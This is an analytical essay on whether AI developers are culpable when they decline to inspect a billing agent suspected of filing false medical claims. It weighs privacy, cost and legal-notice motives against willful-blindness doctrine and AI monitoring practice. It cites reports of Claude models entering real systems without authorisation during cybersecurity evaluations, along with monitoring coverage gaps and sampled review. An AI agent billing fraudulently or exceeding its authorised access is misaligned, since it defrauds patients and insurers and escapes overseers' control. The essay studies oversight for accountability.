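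Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. On real traffic, it helped Anthropic find a network of accounts generating spam for search engines. The individual conversations looked harmless, but their prompts were suspiciously similar. For safety work, Anthropic let a small number of authorised staff trace a group of conversations back to the accounts behind it. Clio spared people from having a stranger read their conversations, but it still had to process those conversations, and some organisations with zero-retention agreements were excluded from the analysis.

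Later research has mostly used such methods to study what people do with AI. Anthropic has used Clio since 2025 for its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people give its models. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google built *Urania* to give a stronger privacy guarantee than Clio's. It adds random noise so that the published results would be almost the same whether or not any one person's conversation was in the data.

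These methods detect some billing frauds better than others. If the agent adds an unperformed blood test to one claim in every hundred across all practices, the total number of blood tests will probably look too high. If it cheats for a single small practice, a system like Clio may discard the group for having too few accounts. Stronger privacy protection makes this problem worse, because a method that hides every individual's contribution will also hide a fraud that affects only a few people.

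### What a check without human readers misses

A developer can use Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to learn about a specific customer, which it can't do with overall totals. But their automated systems look for particular kinds of problems. Anthropic's announcement mentions attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. Help Net Security adds agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by breaking into a database. These systems might not detect an agent that quietly adds a blood test to a bill. To catch that, A would need a detector for false billing, and it has a good idea of what to look for from the three complaints it received.

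A also has to know whether the alarms are right. Suppose its automated check catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If 1% of the month's 400,000 claims are false, the check will flag 3,600 false claims and 7,920 honest ones, or 11,520 in all. An agent that never billed falsely would produce about the same total if the check wrongly flagged 2.9% of honest claims instead of 2%. So A can't rely on the total unless it has measured the check's false alarm rate very accurately.

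A person could settle the question by reading 20 randomly chosen flagged claims. If the first set of figures is right, 31% of flagged claims are false, and the chance that all 20 are honest is less than 1 in 1,000. This still intrudes on 20 patients, but without the automated check A would have been considering intruding on 1,000. An auditor bound to secrecy could read the claims with the names removed.

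Under the two companies' systems, the customer does this last step. That works well if someone has stolen the customer's password, but badly if the customer is responsible for the abuse. If the medical practices are behind the false bills, A will be asking the suspects whether its alerts are correct. Gogia makes the related point that verification is the difficulty, and that OpenAI's system detects abuse without providing a full forensic record. OpenAI's right to end ZDR for a particular customer partly solves this problem.

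Outsiders can't easily tell how well either system protects privacy or how much misuse it catches. When DeepLearning.AI compared them in late August, neither company had published an independent audit. Its article also points out that a company's systems may be able to read data that its employees can't. Software must decrypt a conversation to scan it, and a company can change what the software looks for. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that privacy needn't depend on trust in the company's policy. He describes hardware that keeps data hidden while processing it, and ways for customers to verify what software is running. But he lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

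An automated check would add fairly little intrusion on users' privacy. A's agent already processes all of these records to fill in the claims, and the check would report only suspected false bills. Some people would still see a program that looks for wrongdoing as an invasion of privacy, particularly if its mistakes could lead to an accusation. A could limit the check to false billing and delete the results when the investigation is over. Once such a check exists, privacy is a good reason to use it instead of human readers, but a much weaker reason to do nothing.

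### Child sexual abuse material

American law on child sexual abuse material requires online providers to report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they have actual knowledge of them. It expressly does not require providers to monitor their users or search for such material. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation.

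Congress has a constitutional reason, as well as a privacy one, not to require companies to search. If the law forced them to, courts might treat them as agents of the government. The constitutional limits on warrantless searches would then apply, and prosecutors could lose the evidence. Keeping searches voluntary avoids much of that risk.

OpenAI does search for this material. According to its documentation, it scans image and file inputs when customers submit them, and keeps flagged images for manual review even under ZDR. In its announcement, OpenAI explained the exception by citing the legal duty to report. But that duty begins only when a provider knows of something to report, so OpenAI also chose to look. It made an exception to its strongest privacy promise for a harm it considered serious enough, and told customers in advance.

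A could have written a similar exception for billing fraud into its contracts, and it can still offer one for next month's claims. The comparison is imperfect, because most customers will never submit an image that resembles child abuse, whereas every medical claim contains private information. Still, a promise of zero retention can evidently allow some kinds of inspection.

Congress has decided that a provider does not violate the reporting law by not searching. But a provider that strongly suspected a particular customer and avoided confirming the suspicion could still face a willful blindness argument under another statute that requires proof of knowledge.

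### Systems that nobody can look into

A developer might go further and build a service whose contents it can't inspect. OpenAI is testing what Metz calls private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models process them. Apple, Google and Meta already run systems of roughly this kind, according to the LessWrong essay, though users must still trust the hardware manufacturer, among others. A developer with such a system could truthfully say it had no way to check.

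A file-sharing service made a version of this argument in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003). Aimster let users swap files through instant-messaging networks, and many of them swapped copyrighted music. Its software encrypted the exchanges, and its owner argued that he therefore couldn't know which songs people were copying. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument and upheld a preliminary injunction. Judge Richard Posner wrote, "Willful blindness is knowledge, in copyright law." A service that would otherwise be liable for helping users infringe could not escape liability by using encryption to avoid knowing about the infringement.

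Aimster offered private messaging, but its tutorial's only examples were of sharing copyrighted music, and for $4.95 a month its club gave members the most popular songs at a click. The company produced no evidence that anyone had ever used the service for a lawful purpose. Posner made clear that offering encryption doesn't in itself make a company a contributory infringer, and that privacy is a social benefit even though it has drawbacks.

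The decision therefore helps us distinguish between developers who build the same system at different times. Aimster would be a poor comparison if A had launched its billing agent with private inference to protect patients, before anyone complained. The comparison would be much closer if A introduced private inference after the third complaint so that nobody could examine the claims. A's sincere concern for privacy would still set it apart from a company that wanted to hide, but A would have removed its own means of checking when it had most reason to check.

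*Aimster* is a limited precedent for prosecuting an AI developer. It was a civil case at a preliminary stage, and Posner noted that in copyright law it may be enough that a defendant *should* have known. It was also decided eight years before *Global-Tech* set a stricter test. The decision now carries less weight even in copyright, because the Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (2026) that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can show that intent by proving that the provider induced infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowledge alone is no longer enough, so willful blindness wouldn't be either. Aimster might well have lost under this rule too, because of its tutorial.

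### Verdicts on developer A

In the original example, A refuses both the human reading and the automated check. In a second version, the automated check doesn't exist, and A refuses the human reading, which is the only check available.

| View | Both checks available | Only human reading available |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted equal culpability | As bad as knowing | As bad as knowing, if human reading counts as reasonably available |
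| Sarch's restricted thesis | Probably as bad as knowing | Less bad than knowing, if A tries smaller checks |
| Husak and Callender | Not wilfully ignorant, though probably reckless | The same |
| Luban | Depends on whether A would have carried on if it had known | The same |
| Hellman | Ignorance culpable | Ignorance possibly justified |
| Wieland | Less bad than a greedy knower, but A's refusal of the private check counts against it | Better, if A would have accepted a private check |
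| Yaffe | Nearly as bad as knowing, over a year | Depends on how harmful A believes the reading would be |
| Separate offence of not inspecting | Guilty, if the offence requires no bad motive | Guilty only if human reading was a reasonable step |

On the unrestricted thesis, A's concern for patients' privacy makes no difference, because a twin that knew about the false bills could care about privacy just as much. But if the law flatly prohibited anyone at A from opening the records, and no other check existed, A would be reckless rather than willfully ignorant.

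Sarch's theory gives privacy more weight, since the duty to inform oneself is weaker where investigating would do serious harm. That harm is slight if A uses the automated check. The theory also counts the $60,000 cost as a burden of looking, which helps A somewhat even though A neither considered nor mentioned it. The case for leaving 1,000 files closed is considerably stronger when only human reading is available. But A could still ask patients whether they received the treatment, or have an auditor read 300 claims with the names removed. If 1% of claims are false, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A developer that considered none of these options hasn't taken its duty very seriously.

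Wieland would ask what A would have done if doing right had been easier. In the second version, we have to imagine a check that protects privacy and guess whether A would have accepted it. In the original case, A had that check available and refused it, so concern for patients seems less likely to be its whole reason. A may have refused because it was confused about how the check worked, which would be a better motive than greed.

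Yaffe's model lets us roughly quantify the privacy argument. Suppose the agent will run for a year, earning A $2.4 million and causing $24 million of harm if it bills falsely. As before, a company that knows about the false bills will carry on only if it gives other people's interests less than 0.10 of the weight it gives its own. A company that refuses a single $60,000 automated check at the start shows that it gives them a weight below about 0.104, which is hardly better.

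If the only way to check is for a person to read 1,000 claims, A can count the harm to those patients as a reason not to look. If that harm is $1,000 per patient, the limit rises to about 0.108. The limit for running the agent on a 70% suspicion with no way to check is 0.143, and the refusal shows more disregard than that unless the harm is at least about $4,900 per patient. That figure is plausible for some sensitive records, such as psychotherapy notes that an employer might see. It seems far too high for an ordinary blood test read by an auditor who has promised to keep it secret.

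Even at $4,900 per patient, privacy would not excuse A for leaving the agent on, so A would probably be guilty under a recklessness statute in both versions of the case. A could improve its position by suspending the agent while looking for a check that its patients would accept.

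## Declining to look in order to save compute and staff costs

Developer B refuses both checks to save money. Unlike A, it isn't protecting anyone else, and unlike C, it doesn't want to stay ignorant. If someone offered to tell B for free whether its agent was billing falsely, B would presumably listen, so it's doubtful that B is willfully blind.

### Stinginess and avoidance

*Global-Tech* requires deliberate action to avoid the truth, and if failing to buy a check isn't such an action, B is only reckless. In Sarch's example of ignorance that clearly isn't willful, someone means to look into a question but forgets or gets distracted. B's managers, by contrast, considered a $20,000 check and turned it down.

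Whether that is deliberate depends on how a court reads the word. According to Sarch, most courts look for a purpose of staying ignorant, but some suggest it is enough that the person knew they would stay ignorant. B did know that. But its ignorance was neither its goal nor a means to its goal. Patty, the mother who moved her son's crate, kept the peace *by* not finding out what was in it. B would still have its $20,000 if an employee of one of the medical practices rang up and told it the truth. So B is willfully ignorant only on the wider reading, which Sarch prefers. (A could make the same argument, since it wanted to keep records closed and didn't mind learning the answer some other way.)

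Sarch's example of a corporate refusal involves money too. The chief executive of a car company, CarCo, suspects that its cars emit more carbon dioxide than the law allows and that middle managers are doctoring the tests to hide it. His advisers offer to run a large internal investigation, but he tells them not to bother because the money should go towards finishing the new headquarters. He also orders them never to mention the subject to him again and to avoid discussing it with any engineers or scientists who might know something. His suspicions are correct. Sarch considers him willfully ignorant and thinks his ignorance would be no defence if prosecutors charged him with aiding the fraud.

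That seems right, but mostly because of the order to keep quiet. Refusing the investigation saved money, but the order saved almost none, because a conversation with an engineer would have cost very little. If the chief executive had said only that the headquarters came first, his position would have been much like B's. Since CarCo could pay for the building, it could probably have paid for the investigation, which makes his refusal less reasonable, but he may have been vain about the building and not cared what the investigation would find. If he had spent the money on replacing faulty brakes, his refusal might have been justified, though he would have been just as ignorant.

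How B handled free information therefore helps show whether cost was its real reason. If B turned down the $20,000 check but told staff to keep recording complaints and to report anything new, its stated reason is believable. If it also told them to stop discussing the agent, cost doesn't explain that order. If B kept postponing the check without ever refusing it, Sarch might still treat B as knowing, under his principle about repeated reckless ignorance.

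### A test of reasonable cost

Whatever we call B's fault, we need to know whether it should have paid. American negligence law has a well-known way of approaching such questions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. We can adapt his formula to inspection by adding the chance that looking would help. A developer should inspect when

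*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the model is doing something wrong, *d* is the chance that the inspection would find the wrongdoing and lead the developer to stop it, *H* is the harm that would otherwise follow, and *C* is the cost of inspecting.

Suppose, as before, that an agent that bills falsely costs patients and insurers $2 million a month. Reading 1,000 claims would almost certainly reveal a widespread problem, but some false bills look right on paper and B might be slow to act, so let *d* be 90%. The table also includes a smaller developer that earns $30,000 a month instead of $200,000 and whose agent would do proportionately less harm.

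| Case | *p* | *H* | *p* × *d* × *H* | *C* | Inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, one month | 70% | $2 million | $1,260,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| B with a weak suspicion, one month | 1% | $2 million | $18,000 | $20,000 | No, narrowly |
| B with a weak suspicion, one year | 1% | $24 million | $216,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Small developer, one month | 70% | $300,000 | $189,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Small developer with a weak suspicion, one month | 1% | $300,000 | $2,700 | $20,000 | No |

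B's refusal is clearly unreasonable. The expected benefit of the check is 63 times its cost, and the $60,000 automated check would still return 21 times its cost if it worked as well. To defend the refusal, B would have to argue that a sensible estimate of *p* was about 1%, when its own staff said 70%. At 1%, B could reasonably skip the check if it planned to run the agent for only a month, but for a year-long run, one check at the start would be worth paying for.

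The small developer can fairly complain that 60,000 claims require about as large a sample as 400,000. But it could use a smaller sample, such as the 300 claims suggested for A, which would cost $6,000 at the same $20 a claim and miss a 1% rate of false bills only about 5% of the time. At a 70% suspicion, reading another 700 claims would cost $14,000 and prevent about $9,300 of expected harm, so the small developer could reasonably stop at 300. For B, reading another 700 would prevent about $62,000 of expected harm, so it should read them.

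The formula is troubling because it puts a price on wronging people. Suppose the agent cheats 30 patients a month out of $500 each. The harm is $15,000, so a $20,000 monthly check would never be worthwhile, however strong the suspicion. Few of us would accept that a company may go on defrauding 30 people because finding them would cost more than they lose. Indiana's prosecutors accused Ford's executives of thinking in much this way about the Pinto. The formula only settles how much to spend on looking, so a company that is almost certain it is cheating people must still stop. But that doesn't protect patients when the suspicion is only 20%.

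The other weakness is that the developer supplies the numbers. It can understate *H* by counting only losses that might end in a lawsuit, and if it has never looked, it has little basis for estimating *p*. In B's case this hardly matters, because the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 60 to change the answer. In a close case, a court would do better to ask what a careful outsider would have estimated from the same complaints.

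Using *d* can also excuse a developer too easily. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If monitors catch less, *d* falls and inspection becomes less worthwhile. A developer could then defend its failure to look by citing its model's opacity, even though that opacity is a reason to restrict the model or not to deploy it.

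### What inspection costs

The best published figures are for computing. In January 2025, Anthropic described classifiers that screened requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this overhead and the number of requests wrongly refused made the system less practical to deploy.

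Cunningham and colleagues greatly reduced the computing required by reusing work the model has already done. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for the traffic of one of its models, Claude Opus 4.0. By the formula above, cutting *C* by a factor of more than 20 means a suspicion less than one-twentieth as strong is enough to justify looking. A refusal that was reasonable in January 2025 may therefore have been unreasonable a year later.

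But the 1% covers only running classifiers for one family of dangers. It leaves out the work of developing them and the estimated 1,736 hours people spent trying to break the new system. Broader or more careful inspection takes more computing. OpenAI has a model that reads content against a written policy and reasons about whether it complies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) says such reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. In September 2026, Anthropic said it devoted between 6% and 12% of its computing to safety monitoring, depending on the task, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*.

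Analysing conversations in bulk is far cheaper. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in *Clio* that summarising and grouping 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at late-2024 prices. Of this, $45 would pay for a small model to summarise each conversation, and nearly all the rest for a larger one to label the groups. They assumed that conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that length, B could analyse a month's 400,000 claims with a similar system for about $195. With medical records ten times as long, it would pay about $1,100.

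B's automated check costs $60,000 in the example, and nearly all of that would have to go on work other than the scan itself, such as building a detector for false bills and measuring how often it is wrong. A cheap scan can't replace that work. Tamkin and colleagues warn that *Clio* isn't useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that a pattern is absent. B could save some of the development cost by using the model that OpenAI released in October 2025, which is free to download and classifies text under any policy the user writes, though OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

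None of these publications gives a price for human review. Tamkin and colleagues' estimate includes only the models' fees, not the time staff spend following up on what the system finds. The $20 per claim in the billing example is an assumption, and review could cost much more if it required medical training.

### How much agent activity developers monitor

Most of what developers disclosed in 2026 about monitoring agents concerns agents working inside their own companies, not those that customers use. In March, according to AINews, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal agents' activity went unmonitored, mostly in custom or local deployments.

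Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later found a bigger gap when they tested OpenAI's system between 21 July and 11 August. About 10% of the traffic that OpenAI should have been monitoring from Codex, its coding agent, might have gone unreviewed between May and July. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports this finding and OpenAI's statement that it has fixed most of the faults. The two percentages cover different periods and perhaps different activity, but a developer's own figure for its coverage needs checking.

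By late October, OpenAI said it was monitoring all reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward) and evaluations of its frontier models, as well as its internal use of Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Outside frontier training, alerts reach human responders only during working hours, according to Diario TI. OpenAI also ran the record of July's attack on Hugging Face through its new monitors, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. This suggests that *d* can be high if staff act on the alarm, though OpenAI built these monitors knowing what the attack had looked like.

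Anthropic has published no overall percentage. In its August risk report, it said that most high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring, but it reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some traffic. According to Diario TI, that traffic included the incidents in which Claude models entered real systems without authorisation during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

Sampling can be a sensible way to save money when checking for billing errors but a poor one when checking for rare disasters. B's sample of 1,000 claims would cover almost as small a share, but B is looking for thousands of similar false bills and needs to find only a few. A 0.2% sample of transcripts has a one in 500 chance of including any particular transcript. If ten transcripts contain evidence of a break-in, the chance of catching at least one is only about 2%.

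As far as these accounts show, no developer gave cost as the reason for a gap. OpenAI attributed its small gap in March to where the agents were running. Cost may still have been a factor, since a company that could review everything for free would have little reason to review only one transcript in 500. The closest statement in them is from October 2025 and concerns content on a platform. OpenAI wrote that its reasoning classifier needs so much time and computing that it is hard to use on everything, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what to run it on. Deciding how closely to look is much easier to defend than B's decision not to look at all.

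### Refusing a trivially cheap test

A developer can hardly say it skipped a check to save money if the check costs almost nothing. The preprint *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, October 2025) bases a theory of corporate knowledge partly on this point. The theory is about what companies could learn by searching their own information with AI, but it extends naturally to a developer's logs.

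Perrier gives every available method of finding something out a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + cost ÷ reference cost)

The cost can be time, computing or another resource, and the reference cost determines what counts as high. A fast and accurate method scores close to 1. If a company suspects that a fact is highly probable, has a method with a score near 1 and deliberately doesn't use it, Perrier would treat that as evidence of willful blindness. In one example, a regulator warns a financial firm about transaction patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. A compliance officer could search for them in seconds, but a senior manager tells the team not to run any new searches until the next scheduled audit.

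Perrier is more lenient toward a bank that cuts costs by keeping an outdated system for detecting money laundering. The bank has the data and staff to build a better one, and it misses a large scheme. Perrier thinks a regulator could argue that the bank had constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats it as knowing what it should have found out. That falls short of willful blindness because nobody at the bank was avoiding a particular fact.

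B falls between the two firms. It has a definite suspicion, like the financial firm, but its check costs $20,000 and can't be done in seconds. With a 10% error rate, the check scores 0.82 if the reference cost is $200,000, B's monthly income from the agent, and 0.45 if it is $20,000. Perrier lets the reference cost depend on context, so a court would have to decide what counts as cheap before it could use the formula. The score also leaves out the harm at stake, although Perrier allows the threshold for knowledge to vary with the stakes.

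The proposal is more persuasive as a point about evidence. A cheap and reliable test rules out the most innocent explanation for not looking, though a high score doesn't prove deliberate avoidance. If B also refused to spend $195 on a bulk scan while earning $200,000 a month, we would reasonably start to doubt that money was its reason. B could answer that the scan might miss the fraud, and the warnings about rare behaviour make that answer worth considering.

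### Verdicts on developer B

| View | Verdict on B | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted equal culpability | As bad as knowing | A court that required a purpose of staying ignorant would probably find B only reckless |
| Sarch's restricted thesis | Probably as bad as knowing | A check that cost far more in relation to the harm |
| Husak and Callender | Not wilfully ignorant, though reckless | Evidence that B also wanted a defence |
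| Luban | Less bad than knowing, if B would have stopped | Evidence that B would have carried on anyway |
| Hellman | Ignorance culpable | A much better use for the money, such as a more urgent safety check |
| Wieland | Depends on how much B would have paid for a check | Refusing even a $195 scan would count heavily against it |
| Yaffe | Nearly as bad as knowing, over a year | A check that cost more than the developer could expect to earn after paying for it |
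| Separate offence of not inspecting | Guilty, if the offence requires no bad motive | Proof that B's procedures were reasonable for its size |

Views that disregard motive have to treat A and B alike, so the harm of opening 1,000 patients' files counts as a burden for B too, even though B never considered the patients. Some people will find this hard to accept, because A at least had someone else's interests in mind. Wieland's theory can take this difference in motive into account.

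Husak and Callender are the most lenient towards B, because it isn't preparing a defence. But B still decided that $20,000 matters more than a 70% chance of $2 million in harm to other people, and it is hard to see why B shows them more respect than C shows.

In Yaffe's model, if B refuses a single $20,000 check at the start of a year, the limit on its regard for others is about 0.101. The limit for a developer that knows about the false bills is 0.10, so B is practically as bad.

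The result is different for the small developer if it plans to run its agent for only one more month. If it pays $20,000 for the check, it has a 30% chance of keeping its $30,000 income, so on average it loses $11,000. It would do better to switch the agent off without checking. Its refusal therefore shows no more disregard than ordinary recklessness, with a limit of 0.143. Under the cost formula, paying for the check is still better than running the agent unchecked, because the check would prevent $189,000 of expected harm. But a developer that can't afford to check whether its agent is cheating people can stop using it, which costs this one $30,000, so almost all of its blame comes from leaving the agent on.

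## Declining to look in order to avoid legal notice

Developer C refuses the check because proof of false bills would weaken its legal position, not because of the cost or patients' privacy. Few companies would say so in public, but the reasoning isn't foolish, and some scholars of AI liability think American law encourages it.

### How learning a fact creates liability

Suppose C reads 1,000 claims, finds ten false ones and keeps the agent running. A prosecutor no longer has to argue that a 70% suspicion was enough, because C now knows that its agent bills for services nobody performed. The finding doesn't change what C knew when it filed earlier claims, but it is evidence that some of them were false, and C may have to repay the money.

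Knowledge can also be too general to count as notice. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) discuss chatbots that falsely accuse people of crimes. They think a company may be liable if it knows that its software keeps producing a particular false statement and does nothing, but that knowing it produces some false statements may not be enough. C has only a general suspicion of its agent, and an audit would give it a list of false bills.

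Some legal duties also begin only when a company learns something, as with the American duty to report child sexual abuse material.

Looking also produces documents, and each side in an American civil suit can demand the other's relevant records before trial through discovery. A spreadsheet of false claims would help an insurer prove its losses, and an email about the spreadsheet would help prove that C's managers knew about the claims. If they knew and carried on, a court might award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish conduct such as reckless indifference to other people's rights.

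C might fear a lawsuit like the one that followed the February 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account before the shooting, and the province is suing the company for failing to report the violent activity. The flag doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew an attack was coming, but a plaintiff can start building a case from it. A developer that never scanned conversations would have no flag to account for, though it might have to explain why it didn't scan them.

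C can no longer avoid legal notice entirely. It has received three complaints, and if its staff wrote down their 70% estimate, an opponent can probably obtain it. Deleting the estimate now could be a separate crime.

### Looking through a lawyer

C could also ask a lawyer to run the audit. Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep its communications with its lawyers confidential, even from a court. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell company lawyers during an internal investigation, but not the underlying facts. An insurer suing C might never see the lawyer's report, but it could still demand the claims themselves and pay an expert to read them.

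A privileged audit therefore suits a company that wants to know the truth without producing evidence its opponents could use. It is much less useful to a company that wants to carry on regardless, because C would know about the false bills even if nobody else could read the report. So if C turns down even a privileged audit, it probably wants to remain able to say that it didn't know, rather than just to keep documents from its opponents.

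Other companies look and then limit what their staff record, report or study further. A lawyer might sensibly tell an engineer not to write "this is fraud" about a billing pattern that she has barely examined. The lawyer might also tell her to leave the pattern out of a presentation to executives, cancel the follow-up study, or delete the data. Deleting data that a court will want is usually illegal. Cancelling the study comes closest to C's refusal, because it prevents the company from learning something. Removing a finding can keep the engineer's superiors from learning what she already knows.

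### District of Columbia v. Meta

A dispute involving Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, provides an example of lawyers giving such advice, though it concerns research on teenagers who use social media rather than the behaviour of an AI model. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under the District's consumer protection law. Meta handed over records that included four documents in which its researchers discussed lawyers' advice. It later claimed that the four documents were privileged and asked for them back.

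Judge Yvonne Williams refused in October 2025, in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. She had read the documents, which date from November 2022 to July 2023. By then, Meta was already facing a large federal case in California about teenagers' mental health. According to Williams:

- In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta's knowledge of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them.
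- Another discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the risk in lawsuits.
- The last concerned legal advice about a presentation that researchers had planned to give executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research in order to limit Meta's potential liability.

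Williams rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived its privilege. A Meta executive had publicly denied in 2021 that the company commissioned research and then hid it if its implications were unwelcome, but he had not revealed any legal advice. She ruled against Meta instead under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud. In her court the exception also covers other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system", and she thought obscuring Meta's liability in the California case could qualify.

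Williams found only probable cause, a fairly low standard, and said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had in fact acted on the advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) reports that Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

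Two California courts then considered the same documents and sided with Meta, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). On 12 January 2026, the federal court found no showing that Meta had destroyed the underlying documents. The court had sworn statements from employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and it noted that the versions from before and after the advice still existed. Three days later, a state court in Los Angeles held that the privilege protects advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, provided that nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

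The Chamber, a business federation, and NetChoice, a trade association of online companies, argue that Williams treated ordinary legal work as misconduct. Lawyers often warn employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion or write "this is negligence" in their notes. The brief cites *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, a guide from an association of corporate lawyers. They say all such advice makes a company's liability harder to prove, so very little advice on legal risk would be protected if "obfuscating" liability were enough to remove the privilege.

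They have a good point about the privilege. The California courts' question about destroyed evidence clearly separates advice to write more carefully from advice to hide something, and Williams's reasoning doesn't. But their examples are milder than what Williams describes. Telling a researcher not to exaggerate makes a document more accurate, but telling her to remove a finding because investigators could use it makes the document less informative, even if an earlier draft survives on a server.

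Meta asked the District's appeals court to intervene before the case ended. The court refused on 16 July 2026, holding that Williams had made no clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). Williams's order remains in place, but because that test is hard to meet, the refusal does not show that the court agreed with her reasoning.

The dispute is about who may read the lawyers' advice, and a company can keep advice confidential and still be to blame for following it. But the privilege can make it harder to judge C by its motive. Under the Los Angeles court's rule, a lawyer could tell C not to audit its agent because of what the audit might find, and C could normally keep that conversation secret. A prosecutor would then have to infer C's motive from other evidence.

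Press coverage of the Florida, Arizona and California cases against OpenAI describes no similar document about an AI model. That isn't strong evidence that none exists, because the public learned about Meta's documents only after the company handed them over by mistake, or at least without noticing what they contained.

### The argument that the law penalises looking

C's best defence is that a company which investigates its model can end up worse off in court than one which doesn't. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley made an early version of this argument. Many claims about harmful speech require the defendant to have been at least reckless, so developers might avoid liability "by not inquiring into what their model says or why". Correcting a model can have the same drawback. If a company trains its chatbot not to encourage self-harm, the training records may show that it knew the chatbot could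 encourage it.

They saw a similar problem in Section 230, the American statute that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. A developer might have immunity if its system repeats a stranger's horrific advice word for word, but could lose it by training the model to write something better, because the words would then be more the developer's own.

Ramakrishnan gives a fuller version of this argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026). He notes that companies selling dangerous products already have a commercial reason not to test them, since bad results can hurt their reputation. The prospect of lawsuits gives them more reason, because test results can help a plaintiff prove that the product caused an injury and can show that the company knew of the danger, which opens it to punitive damages. Lawyers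 know the pattern from litigation over toxic substances.

Ramakrishnan thinks the pattern is more worrying in AI. American agencies can order tests of chemicals and investigate unsafe cars, but no comparable regime covers AI development. Society also depends heavily on the developers to discover what their models can do, because so much of the expertise and technology is inside those companies. (The EU's monitoring and reporting duties fill some of this gap for companies that sell there.)

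Ramakrishnan argues that evidence of harm would still be dangerous for a developer to keep under strict liability. C would have to pay for every false bill whatever it knew, so ignorance would no longer protect it, but plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model caused their losses. For example, if someone carries out a cyberattack with a model whose weights anyone can download, the victims may never be able to show which model the attacker used. If the developer had run the model on its own computers, they might have been able to find out from its logs. A developer worried only about lawsuits could therefore prefer to release the weights, even though that is riskier, and under strict liability it wouldn't have to worry that a jury would find that choice careless.

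In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that after an incident, companies and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that investigators' findings get buried to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They cite evidence from cyber insurance and see no reason to think AI will be different. They want governments to change liability and discovery rules so that companies have less to fear from an investigation. They also suggest that insurers require a detailed incident report before settling a major claim.

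### The argument that records protect a developer

The opposing view is that careful developers gain more from looking than they lose. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible companies. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not only by what was usual. In 1932, a court faulted a tugboat operator for having no working radio receiver, although going without one was common. So a developer that fails to test can't be confident of escaping blame just because its competitors don't test either.

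Their other evidence comes mainly from older industries. Researchers who interviewed judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear security found that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure. Aviation regulators require developers to document software throughout its life, and Kierans and colleagues think this has helped the industry innovate by making liability more predictable.

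These comparisons have limited use for an AI developer in 2026. A nuclear operator must keep many of its records, and in the United States a federal law caps its liability for accidents. Neither is generally true of AI companies, so an operator's good experience with documentation doesn't show that a developer would benefit from documenting voluntarily.

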